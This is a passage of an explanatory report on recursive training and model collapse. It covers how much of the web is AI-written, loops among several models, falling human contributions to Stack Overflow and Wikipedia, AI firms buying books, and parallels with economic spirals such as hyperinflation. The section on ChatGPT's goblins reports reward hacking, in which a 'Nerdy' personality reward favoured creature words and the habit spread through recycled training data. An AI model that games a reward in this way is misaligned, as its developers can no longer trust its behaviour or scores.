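- If a fixed number of different examples is enough for every possible language, replay does no harm.
- If the number may depend on the language, replay makes success impossible for some infinite lists of languages, all of which the generator could handle without replay.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, and the opponent eventually shows every valid string, replay does no harm for any list of languages, even an infinite one. It can still defeat the generator for collections too large to list.

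The generator's task is harder if it must name a whole language in each round and the opponent may replay any string from any language the generator has named. This resembles releasing a model that anyone can use to produce text without the developer keeping a record. Replay can then prevent the generator from succeeding even when the number of possible languages is finite.

These are worst cases in which an opponent chooses the most misleading examples, but text on the web is not selected to mislead a generator. The positive results are also limited, because a generator can win the game while producing only a narrow part of the language, as long as each string is valid and new.

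## AI-generated text on the web and in deployed models

Outside the laboratory, models can end up training on other models' output without anyone planning it. People publish AI-generated text, crawlers copy it into archives, and developers filter the archives and train new models on what remains. Researchers have measured how much AI-generated text the archives contain, and they know a little about what survives filtering. Only the companies that make the leading models know how much AI-generated text those models train on.

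### How much of the web AI has written

Most of the evidence comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive grows by three to five billion pages a month, and most language models train partly on filtered versions of it.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls for the Pew Research Center. They used a detector called Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In July 2026, 10 per cent of pages scored at least 0.2, the study's threshold, which includes pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited.

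Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35 per cent. But the Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which were probably false alarms. It agreed with a commercial detector from the same company on 96 per cent of pages, but the two would have agreed on about 90 per cent by chance, because most pages are human-written.

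A month later, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gave a much higher estimate. The team examined 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to 2026, counted only those with at least 500 characters of main text, and corrected for detector errors. They estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For English-language pages, the figure was 33 per cent, more than three times Pew's, although both teams used Open Pangram.

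Part of the gap comes from the correction. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The detector caught 72 per cent of the AI texts in one standard collection. Correcting Pew's 10 per cent for that detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives about 13 per cent. Only 58 per cent of the archive's pages had enough text for Visokay and colleagues to include them. If all the AI pages were among those, the AI share of those pages would be about 22 per cent. Pew's cut-off was probably also stricter, in which case it would have missed more AI text.

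The higher estimate depends heavily on the correction. The detector flagged 28.5 per cent of pages from before 2022 that mix English with another language, though there was hardly any AI text then. That is more than the 20 per cent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for such pages in 2026. The detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI examples in non-English text, and all of those examples came from models of about 2023.

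The share of AI pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This acceleration could happen without models getting worse, if more people publish AI text or people write less themselves, so it is not evidence of a vicious circle.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites and used a stricter definition. A site qualified only if most of its text came from a model with little human input. The study judged each site on 15 pages. Of 117,069 sites sampled from 2020 to 2026, 7.3 per cent qualified. Among sites that first appeared in the sample in the first seven months of 2026, 20.9 per cent did.

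Their method wrongly flagged only 0.12 per cent of human-written sites, but it misses text from newer models. In September 2026 they built 67 sites with the AI tool from Wix, a website company, and the method missed every one. It also missed all the sites they generated with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates are therefore lower bounds, and a levelling-off might mean only that AI text has become harder to detect. The share among new sites reached 25 per cent in the first half of 2025 and then dipped.

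### From web pages to training data

None of these figures measures the share of AI text in training data. The 35 per cent is for recently dated pages, but developers can also use pages from earlier crawls. Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that if a developer took equal numbers of pages from every crawl between January 2019 and August 2026, about 6 per cent of those pages would contain AI text. If the developer used only the August 2026 crawl, 24 per cent would.

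The amount of AI text in a crawl also depends on which sites it covers. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least linked. For government and university sites, the figure was about 6 per cent. Developers who favour such sites, or add books and old code, get less AI text than a random crawl contains. Models also learn from tokens, not pages, so a long human article counts for more than a short AI one.

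Ordinary quality filters do not keep AI text out. Before classifying sites, He and Govindan applied the filter from Dolma, an open collection of training text. It removes pages with problems such as heavy repetition or too few common English words. All the AI-dominated sites they found had enough pages that passed the filter to be classified. They do not report whether it removed AI pages more often than human ones. A commercial detector recognised all the new Wix pages they tested as AI-generated, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their own method.

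Outsiders depend on developers to disclose what deployed models were trained on. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) reviewed published descriptions of training data. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, and later versions reused some old data and added new data. Reports since 2023 mostly omit these details. Myakala and colleagues conclude that we have to presume any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree.

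The deliberate use of synthetic data is better documented. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a family of Portuguese language models whose makers generated extra training text to fill gaps in the web data. They started from 15 datasets, including Cosmopedia-v2, which was written by a language model. One model's text therefore helped to produce a second model's text, which was used to train a third. This passes the return test, but the loop was not closed, because the 15 datasets also included human sources such as Wikipedia.

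### ChatGPT's goblins

Model output can also return to training without reaching the web. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and by more with GPT-5.4.

Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that contained those words.

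An outside researcher quoted by Northeastern University (2026) called this reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score. Mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses rose about fortyfold between December and March.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for that style. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours answers with creature words, the model produces more such answers, and some of them become fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

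The episode therefore involved both a faulty reward and recycled output, but the evidence for the reward's role is much stronger. OpenAI measured the reward's bias directly. It also found recycled answers in the fine-tuning data, but reports no comparison between models trained with and without them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if fine-tuning passed the habit on. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it too.

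The growth also doesn't prove that the gain is above one. If the reward adds new goblins in every round, the habit can grow for several generations even though fine-tuning passes on only part of it.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid those words in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. None of these steps required new human writing. The episode is a poor example of model collapse, because OpenAI reported no fall in test scores or general loss of variety, and the word that spread had been rare.

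### Loops among several models

The web mixes text from many companies' models, so a model trained on it can pick up both knowledge and faults from the others. Vu and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models. One model in each pair first learned from science questions and the other from school mathematics problems, and both also trained on the same collection of books. In later rounds, the models trained on their original data, the pair's pooled output, or equal parts of each.

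The table gives the test loss of the 1-billion-parameter Llama models before and after 15 generations.

| Model output in training data | Science model, science | Science model, maths | Maths model, maths | Maths model, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

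When trained on an equal mixture, each model got better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. The synthetic text contained human knowledge that the model trained on it lacked. When trained on model output alone, the maths model lost much of its skill at maths.

The models also became more alike. With the equal mixture, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means the same meaning. With no model output in the training data, it fell to 0.70. Some of this convergence is harmless, since two models that both learn the right answer will agree more often. It becomes a problem if they share mistakes, because then neither can correct the other.

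A second model therefore counts as an outside source for the first, but not for the pair. If a fact was in neither model's training data, the two models cannot recover it by exchanging text.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, worked out when a larger network is stable. Each model trains on its own human data plus output from models in the network. Let $\beta_i$ be an upper limit on how much model $i$ magnifies a small disturbance in its synthetic data, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of those data that comes from model $j$. The disturbance dies out if the matrix with entries

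$$D_{ij}=\beta_i w_{ij}$$

has a spectral radius below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a disturbance per round in the long run, so it puts an upper limit on the gain of the whole network.

A network can still be stable if one of its models amplifies errors. If model A multiplies errors from model B by 1.5, and B multiplies errors from A by 0.5, a full circuit multiplies them by 0.75. But the effects of several weak links can add together. Suppose each of two models takes half its synthetic data from itself and half from the other, and each has a $\beta$ of 1.2. Each link multiplies errors by only 0.6, but two links feed each model, so the spectral radius is 1.2 and stability is no longer guaranteed.

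When two models train on each other's output, access to different human data limits how alike they become. Suppose the average of some feature is 0 in one model's human data and 9 in the other's, and each model trains on equal parts of its own human data and the other's output. If both models fit these mixtures perfectly, their averages settle at 3 and 6. A third of the original difference remains because each model keeps training on its own human data.

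Wei and colleagues tested four image generators on small photographs. More synthetic data made the images worse, and the models generally became more alike when they trained on output from more of the others. Models that trained only on their own output and human data stayed more different from one another, but this was partly because they had become unstable, so not all of the difference was useful.

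*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tests whether several models decay more slowly than one. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again. A single model did best at first, but over ten rounds the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. With larger models, the group of 16 did best.

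Adding 10 per cent original text to each round reduced the advantage of having more models but did not remove it. Part of the advantage may come from the design, because each of 16 models trains on only a sixteenth of the pool and so gets less bad data per round. The researchers acknowledge this, but their further tests suggest it doesn't explain the whole result. All the models also started from the same pretrained network, so the experiment provides little evidence about competing companies' models.

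Models' answers can become more similar even without retraining if the models retrieve text from a shared collection. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) started with a collection of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, shared by models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote a sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the collection. By the end, 90 per cent of the posts were synthetic, and a measure of the distance between the models' answers had fallen from about 20 to 5. The experiment tested only one narrow question, but chatbots that search the web could form such a loop much faster than companies can train new models.

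### Evidence from deployed models

Language models' scores on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and science rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, while the share of web pages with AI text roughly doubled. This is strong evidence that AI text is not yet causing a general decline in their ability. If it is harming the skills these tests measure, other improvements have more than made up for it.

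The gains do not rule out such damage, because developers have also improved their filtering, training methods and use of computing power, and they reward models for answers that a program can check. A model trained the same way on cleaner text might have improved even more. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training data can contain reworded versions of test questions, which would raise scores without a matching rise in general ability.

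Checks for copied wording cannot rule out test questions in training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched rephrased web text for runs of ten words that also appear in common tests. In the worst case, only 0.057 per cent of documents contained one. But a thoroughly reworded question would pass the same check, and outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models.

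Most of these tests also have one correct answer per question, so they don't measure the tails of a model's distribution. A model could get better at physics while losing its ability to write in a regional dialect or to tell a story in more than one good way.

The style of web text offers a weak clue about whether models reinforce one another's habits. Bestvater and colleagues counted words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was 26 again in early 2026. Use of em dashes doubled between early 2024 and early 2026. Neither pattern isolates the effect of recursive training, because developers deliberately change their models' style and newer models may favour words not on the list.

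To provide better evidence, developers could start by publishing the share of training tokens that models wrote, after all filtering and weighting, and saying how much of that text they had generated on purpose. They would also need to state the detector's error rates, since the same crawl can appear to contain 10 or 33 per cent AI pages.

To isolate the effect of the web's AI text, researchers could train identical models on equal amounts of text from an old crawl, a recent crawl, and the recent crawl with AI text removed. They could then test the models on new human writing, but would need to score rare words, facts and styles separately to detect any general loss. The old crawl would lack recent events, so the most important comparison would be between the two recent versions. Researchers would then have to repeat the process with the models' own output to learn whether an early loss makes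 later losses larger.

Companies could also save samples from each model before and after post-training, using the same prompts at a temperature of 1. Comparing these samples over several years would show which outputs became rarer. For the goblins, a single experiment would be enough. OpenAI could fine-tune the same model with and without the recycled answers and compare how often each version mentioned goblins.

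## The supply and price of human writing

People who get an answer from a chatbot may never ask the question in public, so later models have no public replies to learn from. This could create a second loop, driven by people's choices, in which AI answers reduce public writing, later models have less human data to learn from, and those models give worse answers. The loop is a vicious circle only if worse answers reduce public writing further, but they might instead send people back to human sources.

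An archive cannot fully replace new writing, because facts change. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on a mixture of its own output and fresh text describing 2,000 fictional facts. The faster the facts changed, the more often the model gave outdated answers.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI answers displace public writing comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly.

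They counted weekly posts for 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 25 weeks after it. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. It assumes that without ChatGPT all the sites would have followed similar trends, as they had before the release. By this measure, ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by 15 per cent on average and by about 25 per cent after six months. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. The researchers also report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* used a different method and found a drop of about 20 per cent within 15 weeks.

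Posts on Stack Overflow were falling before ChatGPT's release, from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They fell to about 40,000 within six months of the release, then more slowly to 30,000 by May 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports a larger fall of 76 per cent in new questions, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. That includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

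Easy questions declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about 33 to 7 per cent of the total, while advanced ones had risen from 15 to 54 per cent. Topics with few earlier questions also made up a larger share than before, mostly because of advanced questions.

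Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total shrank as their share grew. If the Python percentages held for the whole site, and advanced questions had already reached 54 per cent by December 2024, users would have asked about 13,800 of them that month, compared with 16,300 in November 2022.

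Some of the remaining answers may also come partly from language models. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that people who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT's release asked fewer afterwards and answered more. Their answers became more similar to those of GPT-3.5, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Established answerers wrote less. Part of the change in roles may come from how the study chose its groups, since people who ask unusually many questions in one year tend to ask fewer in the next.

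The loss of public answers has not yet visibly harmed models' programming ability, which kept improving after Stack Overflow had lost most of its new questions. Program tests now supply some of the outside information that answerers used to provide. AI companies also see what people ask their chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this information has moved from a public site to private companies, which gives today's leading companies an advantage over new competitors.

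### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, but there is less evidence that it has lost writers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Pew Research Center. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington study which estimated that the AI summaries Google places above its search results reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5 per cent. Google disputes the measure.

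The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites a 23 per cent fall in visits to the site between 2022 and 2025. Its writer doubts that AI is the main cause and points to younger people's preference for short fragments of information over articles.

The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. But *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors for most of the languages it examined. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that, among articles no more than six months old, edits increased for those unlike ChatGPT's output and stayed about level for those similar to it. ChatGPT may therefore have prevented some growth, but this is much weaker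 evidence of harm than the fall on Stack Overflow. Wikipedia could still lose editors later because it has lost readers.

### Do worse models send people back?

Le's mathematical model shows how the loop could correct itself. People can find out a fact for themselves, at a cost, or ask an AI model for free. Everyone then writes down what they learned, and the next AI model trains on that writing plus some text that the current one writes directly.

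In Le's main example, a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes 0.3 off that, leaving 0.7. Asking the AI model is therefore better as long as it is right more than 70 per cent of the time. Five per cent of facts change between one model and the next. If everyone asked a model that was 90 per cent accurate and nobody found anything out, accuracy would fall to about 86, 81, 77, 73 and just under 70 per cent over five releases. Finding things out would then be the better choice, and people would start adding new facts to the training data again.

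The system settles where the two choices are equally good, with the AI model at 70 per cent accuracy. If copying is perfect, the share of training text that must come from people who found things out is

$$f^*=\frac{u(1-c)}{c(1-u)}$$

where $u$ is the share of facts that change and $c$ is the cost of finding out. In the example this is about 12 per cent. If models directly write 60 per cent of the training text, about 31 per cent of people must find things out to supply it. With the fresh share fixed at 12 per cent, a small departure in accuracy shrinks by about a sixth with each release, a gain of 0.83, even before people react.

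Le predicts that people will be no better off on average than without AI, because they lose as much in accuracy as they save in effort. They do better if they can check an answer with little effort and look further only when it is wrong. With the effort of checking set at 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.93. Le has not tested these predictions with real users.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) also finds a stable mixture of human and AI work, but with a lasting loss. In its model, two people share the benefits of a joint project, and AI gets worse as more people use it. Each person saves effort by using AI but bears only a small part of the damage. In one example, half the population ends up using AI, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25 and stays there.

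People can return to human sources only if those sources are still useful. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) describes a forum that becomes more valuable as more people use it and an AI model that gets worse the longer it goes without new training. In the paper's example, the AI model is worth 3 when new and loses half its value each round, while the forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and 0 if nobody does. After two rounds the AI model is worth 0.75, so everyone would be better off if they all returned to the forum. But if they all start with the AI model and always choose whichever service was better in the last round, nobody returns, because the empty forum is worth 0.

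Such a forum could decline in a vicious circle even while AI models improve. When users leave, there are fewer good answers, so more users leave. On Stack Overflow, experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a smaller audience had made answering less rewarding. But the decline was slowing up to May 2024, which gives no sign that this effect was accelerating. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that retraining fully restores the AI model no matter how few people use the forum, so they describe the trap for users but not the loss of training data.

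*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a vicious circle that better AI can set off. When people work out a problem, they learn something about their own situation and add a little to general knowledge. Good personal advice from AI lets them skip the effort, so general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks. General knowledge makes further learning more worthwhile, so as it is lost, people put in even less effort. If people readily cut back on effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears.

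In this model the AI's personal advice stays accurate while general knowledge vanishes, so people have no reason to go back to learning for themselves. If the advice deteriorated too, some might start learning again, as they do in Le's model. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that curiosity, professional norms and institutional duties can sustain effort even when AI answers are good. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical people and no overlap between generations, and argues that overlap would change its stability results.

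### What developers pay for

Scarcity could also increase the supply of human writing by raising its price. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language models will exhaust the stock of high-quality public human text between 2026 and 2032, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article about AI companies buying old books. Later models can still train on the same text, but developers will have no unused text of this kind to add to their datasets.

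Some developers already pay for access. OpenAI has made agreements with Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit. The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and limits some automated copying, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). These payments can help keep a site running, but they do not by themselves reward the volunteers who write for it.

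Developers also buy printed books. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal judge, in a lawsuit involving Anthropic, ruled that training AI on legally purchased books was fair use. Anthropic told the magazine that it buys books through ordinary commercial markets and does not acquire or destroy rare ones. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, 404 Media reporters hid a tracking device in a book from an order of about 1,000. It led them to a Las Vegas site where Amazon scans books for AI training and destroys them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that booksellers had been receiving large anonymous orders from buyers who seemed not to care about the price.

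Old books contain no AI text, and ISBNdb, a book database company, used this as a selling point to AI developers, according to 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. After the coverage, ISBNdb withdrew the offer, called it a test of market interest and denied ever buying, scanning or selling a book for AI training, 404 Media later reported. TechSpot quotes a manager at the online marketplace Alibris confirming that new bulk buyers had appeared, but nothing directly ties them to particular AI companies.

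Buying old books enlarges the archive but produces no new writing, since a second-hand sale pays the bookseller and not the author. Licences can pay authors, but the offers may be too low to encourage new work. TMTPost quotes an executive at Packt Publishing who said that AI companies were offering about $10 per book for a permanent licence, which is a hundredth of a cent per word for a book of 100,000 words.

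*Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) argues that AI cannot completely displace human creators. If it did, AI content would be worth less than it cost to make, and somebody would profit by returning to human work. On this argument, human writing would not stop completely, but it could still fall far below what models or readers need.

### Why prices may correct too little

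A website that publishes synthetic text makes clean data harder to find, but it doesn't bear the cost. If an AI-written page saves its publisher $5 and costs each of 100 developers 10 cents in extra filtering or lost quality, the developers lose $10 in total, but the publisher still gains by posting it. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. Public human writing has the opposite problem, because the writer does the work while most of the benefit goes to other people.

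Buyers also cannot easily tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) compares this to a market for "lemons", the economists' term for bad used cars that look like good ones. Suppose a buyer would pay $10 for a human text and $2 for a synthetic one. If half the texts on offer are synthetic and the buyer can't tell which, the buyer will pay at most $6. Writers who need $8 leave the market, so the average quality and the price fall further. This passes the gain test without any model getting worse.

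Reliable proof of human authorship would stop this unravelling. An old book's printing date provides that proof, but a new essay has no equivalent. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov proposes a subsidy for human data, to pay writers for benefits that the market price leaves out. Whoever pays the subsidy would still have to tell human writing from synthetic text, or the money would also go to people who pass off AI output as their own.

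When a developer pays for good human data, other developers may gain nothing. TMTPost points out that scans of purchased books go into private databases, whereas libraries usually digitise books so that the public can read them. Ten companies may each pay to scan the same popular book while none scans an obscure one.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) suggests that AI companies could keep more knowledge public by sending forums the questions their models cannot answer, which people there would answer publicly. But the questions most useful for training are often not the ones that attract contributors.

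### Writing with few buyers

Companies have the strongest reason to pay for text that will improve answers for many customers. Text in a language with 10,000 speakers, or about the history of one valley, brings in little revenue, although it may cost as much per page to collect as text in a major language. Rare outputs are also the most likely to disappear in recursive training, so commercial demand may be weakest where fresh data would help most.

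Bulk buying can miss such material altogether. According to a bookseller in a 404 Media report quoted by FlowingData, very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN, the standard number that identifies a published book. Many old local publications and privately printed memoirs have none, and oral knowledge may never have been written down. Obscure books that do have an ISBN may be bought, scanned and destroyed. TMTPost says that bulk orders have included local histories and books in minority languages, and warns that some may have no other surviving copy. If a company destroys such a book, its scan may be the only remaining text.

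The studies of Stack Overflow are somewhat reassuring about specialised topics. The number of questions fell less for programming languages that fewer people use, probably because AI answers were poorer there and people still needed each other's help. But this helps only with topics that a community already writes about, and the effect may weaken as models improve.

Local collections and models could fill some of the gaps. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares one global AI system with several that each learn from local or specialised data. In its mathematical model, replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. A public archive or a local university could pay people to record knowledge that has no commercial buyer and keep the results open to every developer.

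## Where the comparison with economic spirals and cycles holds and fails

Economists have applied the idea of a vicious circle to hyperinflation, poverty and depressions, which do not all behave the same way. In a spiral, each round moves the system further from where it started. In a trap, the system stays in a bad state, but a large enough push would move it to a better one, where it would also stay. In a cycle, a rise eventually causes a fall, which causes another rise. Someone who expects a single addition of human data to fix model collapse is treating it as a trap, and someone who expects the collapse to pass on its own is treating it as a cycle.

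### When inflation feeds itself

The economist Phillip Cagan studied seven hyperinflations in *The Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation* (1956). Inflation reduces what money can buy, so people who expect more inflation hold less money. Econlib, an online economics library, explains that households buy physical goods instead, which pushes prices up further. If the higher prices make people expect still more inflation, the process repeats.

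Two numbers determine whether inflation can feed itself. Let $\alpha$ be the percentage by which people cut their money holdings, measured by what the money buys, when expected inflation rises by one percentage point. Let $\beta$ be how fast they revise their expectations, as a fraction of the gap between actual and expected inflation. If expected inflation rises by one point, people spend money until prices have risen by about $\alpha$ per cent, which raises expected inflation by a further $\alpha\beta$ points. The loop amplifies if

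$$\alpha\beta > 1$$

The same condition follows from Cagan's equations in continuous time. If $E$ is expected inflation, $\pi$ actual inflation and $\mu$ the growth rate of the money supply, then $\pi = \mu + \alpha\,dE/dt$ and $dE/dt = \beta(\pi - E)$. Together they give

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha\beta}\,(\mu - E)$$

Expected inflation moves towards the growth rate of money when $\alpha\beta$ is below one and away from it when $\alpha\beta$ is above one.

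QuantEcon's *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations* works through a version with separate time periods, in which $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their product is 0.5, so the loop has positive feedback but does not run away. A one-time 1 per cent increase in the money supply first raises prices by 2 per cent, and they then fall back towards a 1 per cent increase. If $\alpha$ were 12, the product would be 1.2, and expected inflation would grow by half every period even if the government printed no more money. With separate periods, the loop can also be unstable when the product is just below one. In this example, inflation swings up and down ever more widely if the product is between 0.95 and 1.

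Cagan's estimates generally fell on the stable side. Kiguel (1989), in *Budget Deficits, Stability, and the Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation*, quotes Cagan's conclusion that self-generating inflations could occur, but "so far they have just not been observed". On this reading, prices rose explosively because governments printed money ever faster, and the loop through expectations only added to the rise. ChatGPT's goblins are a possible parallel, with the faulty reward corresponding to the money printing.

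Recursive training also has a gain that combines two responses. Sampling at a low temperature $T$ enlarges one output's lead over another, and a share $\lambda$ of fresh data shrinks it, so the gain near an even split between the two outputs is $(1-\lambda)/T$. The lead is multiplied by this gain each round, whereas Cagan's product determines only whether inflation runs away. The speed of inflation also depends on how quickly people revise their expectations.

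### Governments that print to cover a deficit

Hyperinflation has a second loop through the government's budget. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Hyperinflation* explains that the government receives taxes after a delay, during which they lose value. Higher inflation therefore enlarges the deficit, and the government prints more money to cover it.

Even without that delay, a deficit can be too large for any steady rate of inflation to cover. Suppose people hold $e^{-\alpha\pi}$ units of money, measured by what it buys, when inflation is steady at $\pi$. Printing then raises

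$$\pi e^{-\alpha\pi}$$

in each period. This amount peaks when $\pi = 1/\alpha$, because higher inflation makes people hold so little money that the government collects less. If $\alpha$ is 5, the peak comes at 20 per cent inflation and equals about 7.4 per cent of the money people would hold without inflation. A government that needs 8 per cent can't raise it at any steady rate. In Kiguel's model inflation then accelerates without limit.

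If the deficit is 7 per cent, two steady inflation rates cover it, about 14 per cent and about 27 per cent, but only the lower rate is stable. A government that lets its deficit rise to 8 per cent and later cuts it back to 7 may therefore act too late. Once inflation has reduced people's money holdings below the level that goes with the 27 per cent rate, it keeps accelerating unless the government cuts the deficit below 7 per cent. Similarly, in Truong and Truong's equation for recursive training, repairing a collapsed model can take more fresh data than keeping a balanced one balanced.

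Kiguel obtains the acceleration by assuming that people adjust their money holdings gradually. If they adjust at once and foresee prices perfectly, large deficits in the same model can lead only to runaway deflation. So whether an economic loop amplifies a change, and in which direction, depends on details of behaviour that are hard to observe. But in recursive training, developers choose the sampling temperature.

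### Debt, regional decline and wages

Irving Fisher described another economic spiral in 1933. In a depression, debtors sell assets to repay their debts. The sales push prices down, and lower prices make the remaining debt heavier. If borrowers repay 10 per cent of what they owe while prices fall by 20 per cent, the remaining debt is worth 12.5 per cent more in goods than the whole debt was before. If prices fall by only 5 per cent, the burden shrinks. Fisher thought that such a depression would end by itself only after nearly everyone had gone bankrupt, but that a government could end it sooner by raising prices.

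The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal applied a similar idea to whole societies and called it cumulative causation. In his 1957 example, a town loses part of its industry. The unemployed spend less, other firms lose customers and stop investing, and workers move away. Tax revenue falls just as more people need public services. Myrdal thought changes in a society normally reinforce one another and tend towards balance only in exceptional cases.

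His chain of causes passes the return test, but a decline that reinforces itself can still stop. If each dollar of lost income causes a further loss of 80 cents, an initial loss of $1 grows to a total of $5 and the decline stops. If each dollar causes a further loss of $1.10, the decline accelerates. Someone who knows only that every link in the chain makes things worse cannot tell these cases apart.

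Wages and prices are a good test because economists have often feared that they would spiral. Workers ask for higher pay when prices rise, and firms raise prices when wages do. In *Wage-Price Spirals*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Alvarez, Bluedorn and colleagues (2022) searched the records of advanced economies since the 1960s for periods in which both price inflation and wage growth increased in at least three of four consecutive quarters. They found 79 such periods.

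Only a minority of the 79 episodes showed further acceleration after eight quarters. On average, inflation and wage growth levelled off. In most countries the main wage data begin after the high inflation of the 1970s, but a longer series on manufacturing wages gave 100 episodes and the same pattern. In one exception, which began in the United States in 1973 after an oil embargo, price inflation rose for five more quarters, but wage growth did not increase, so wages and prices weren't driving each other up.

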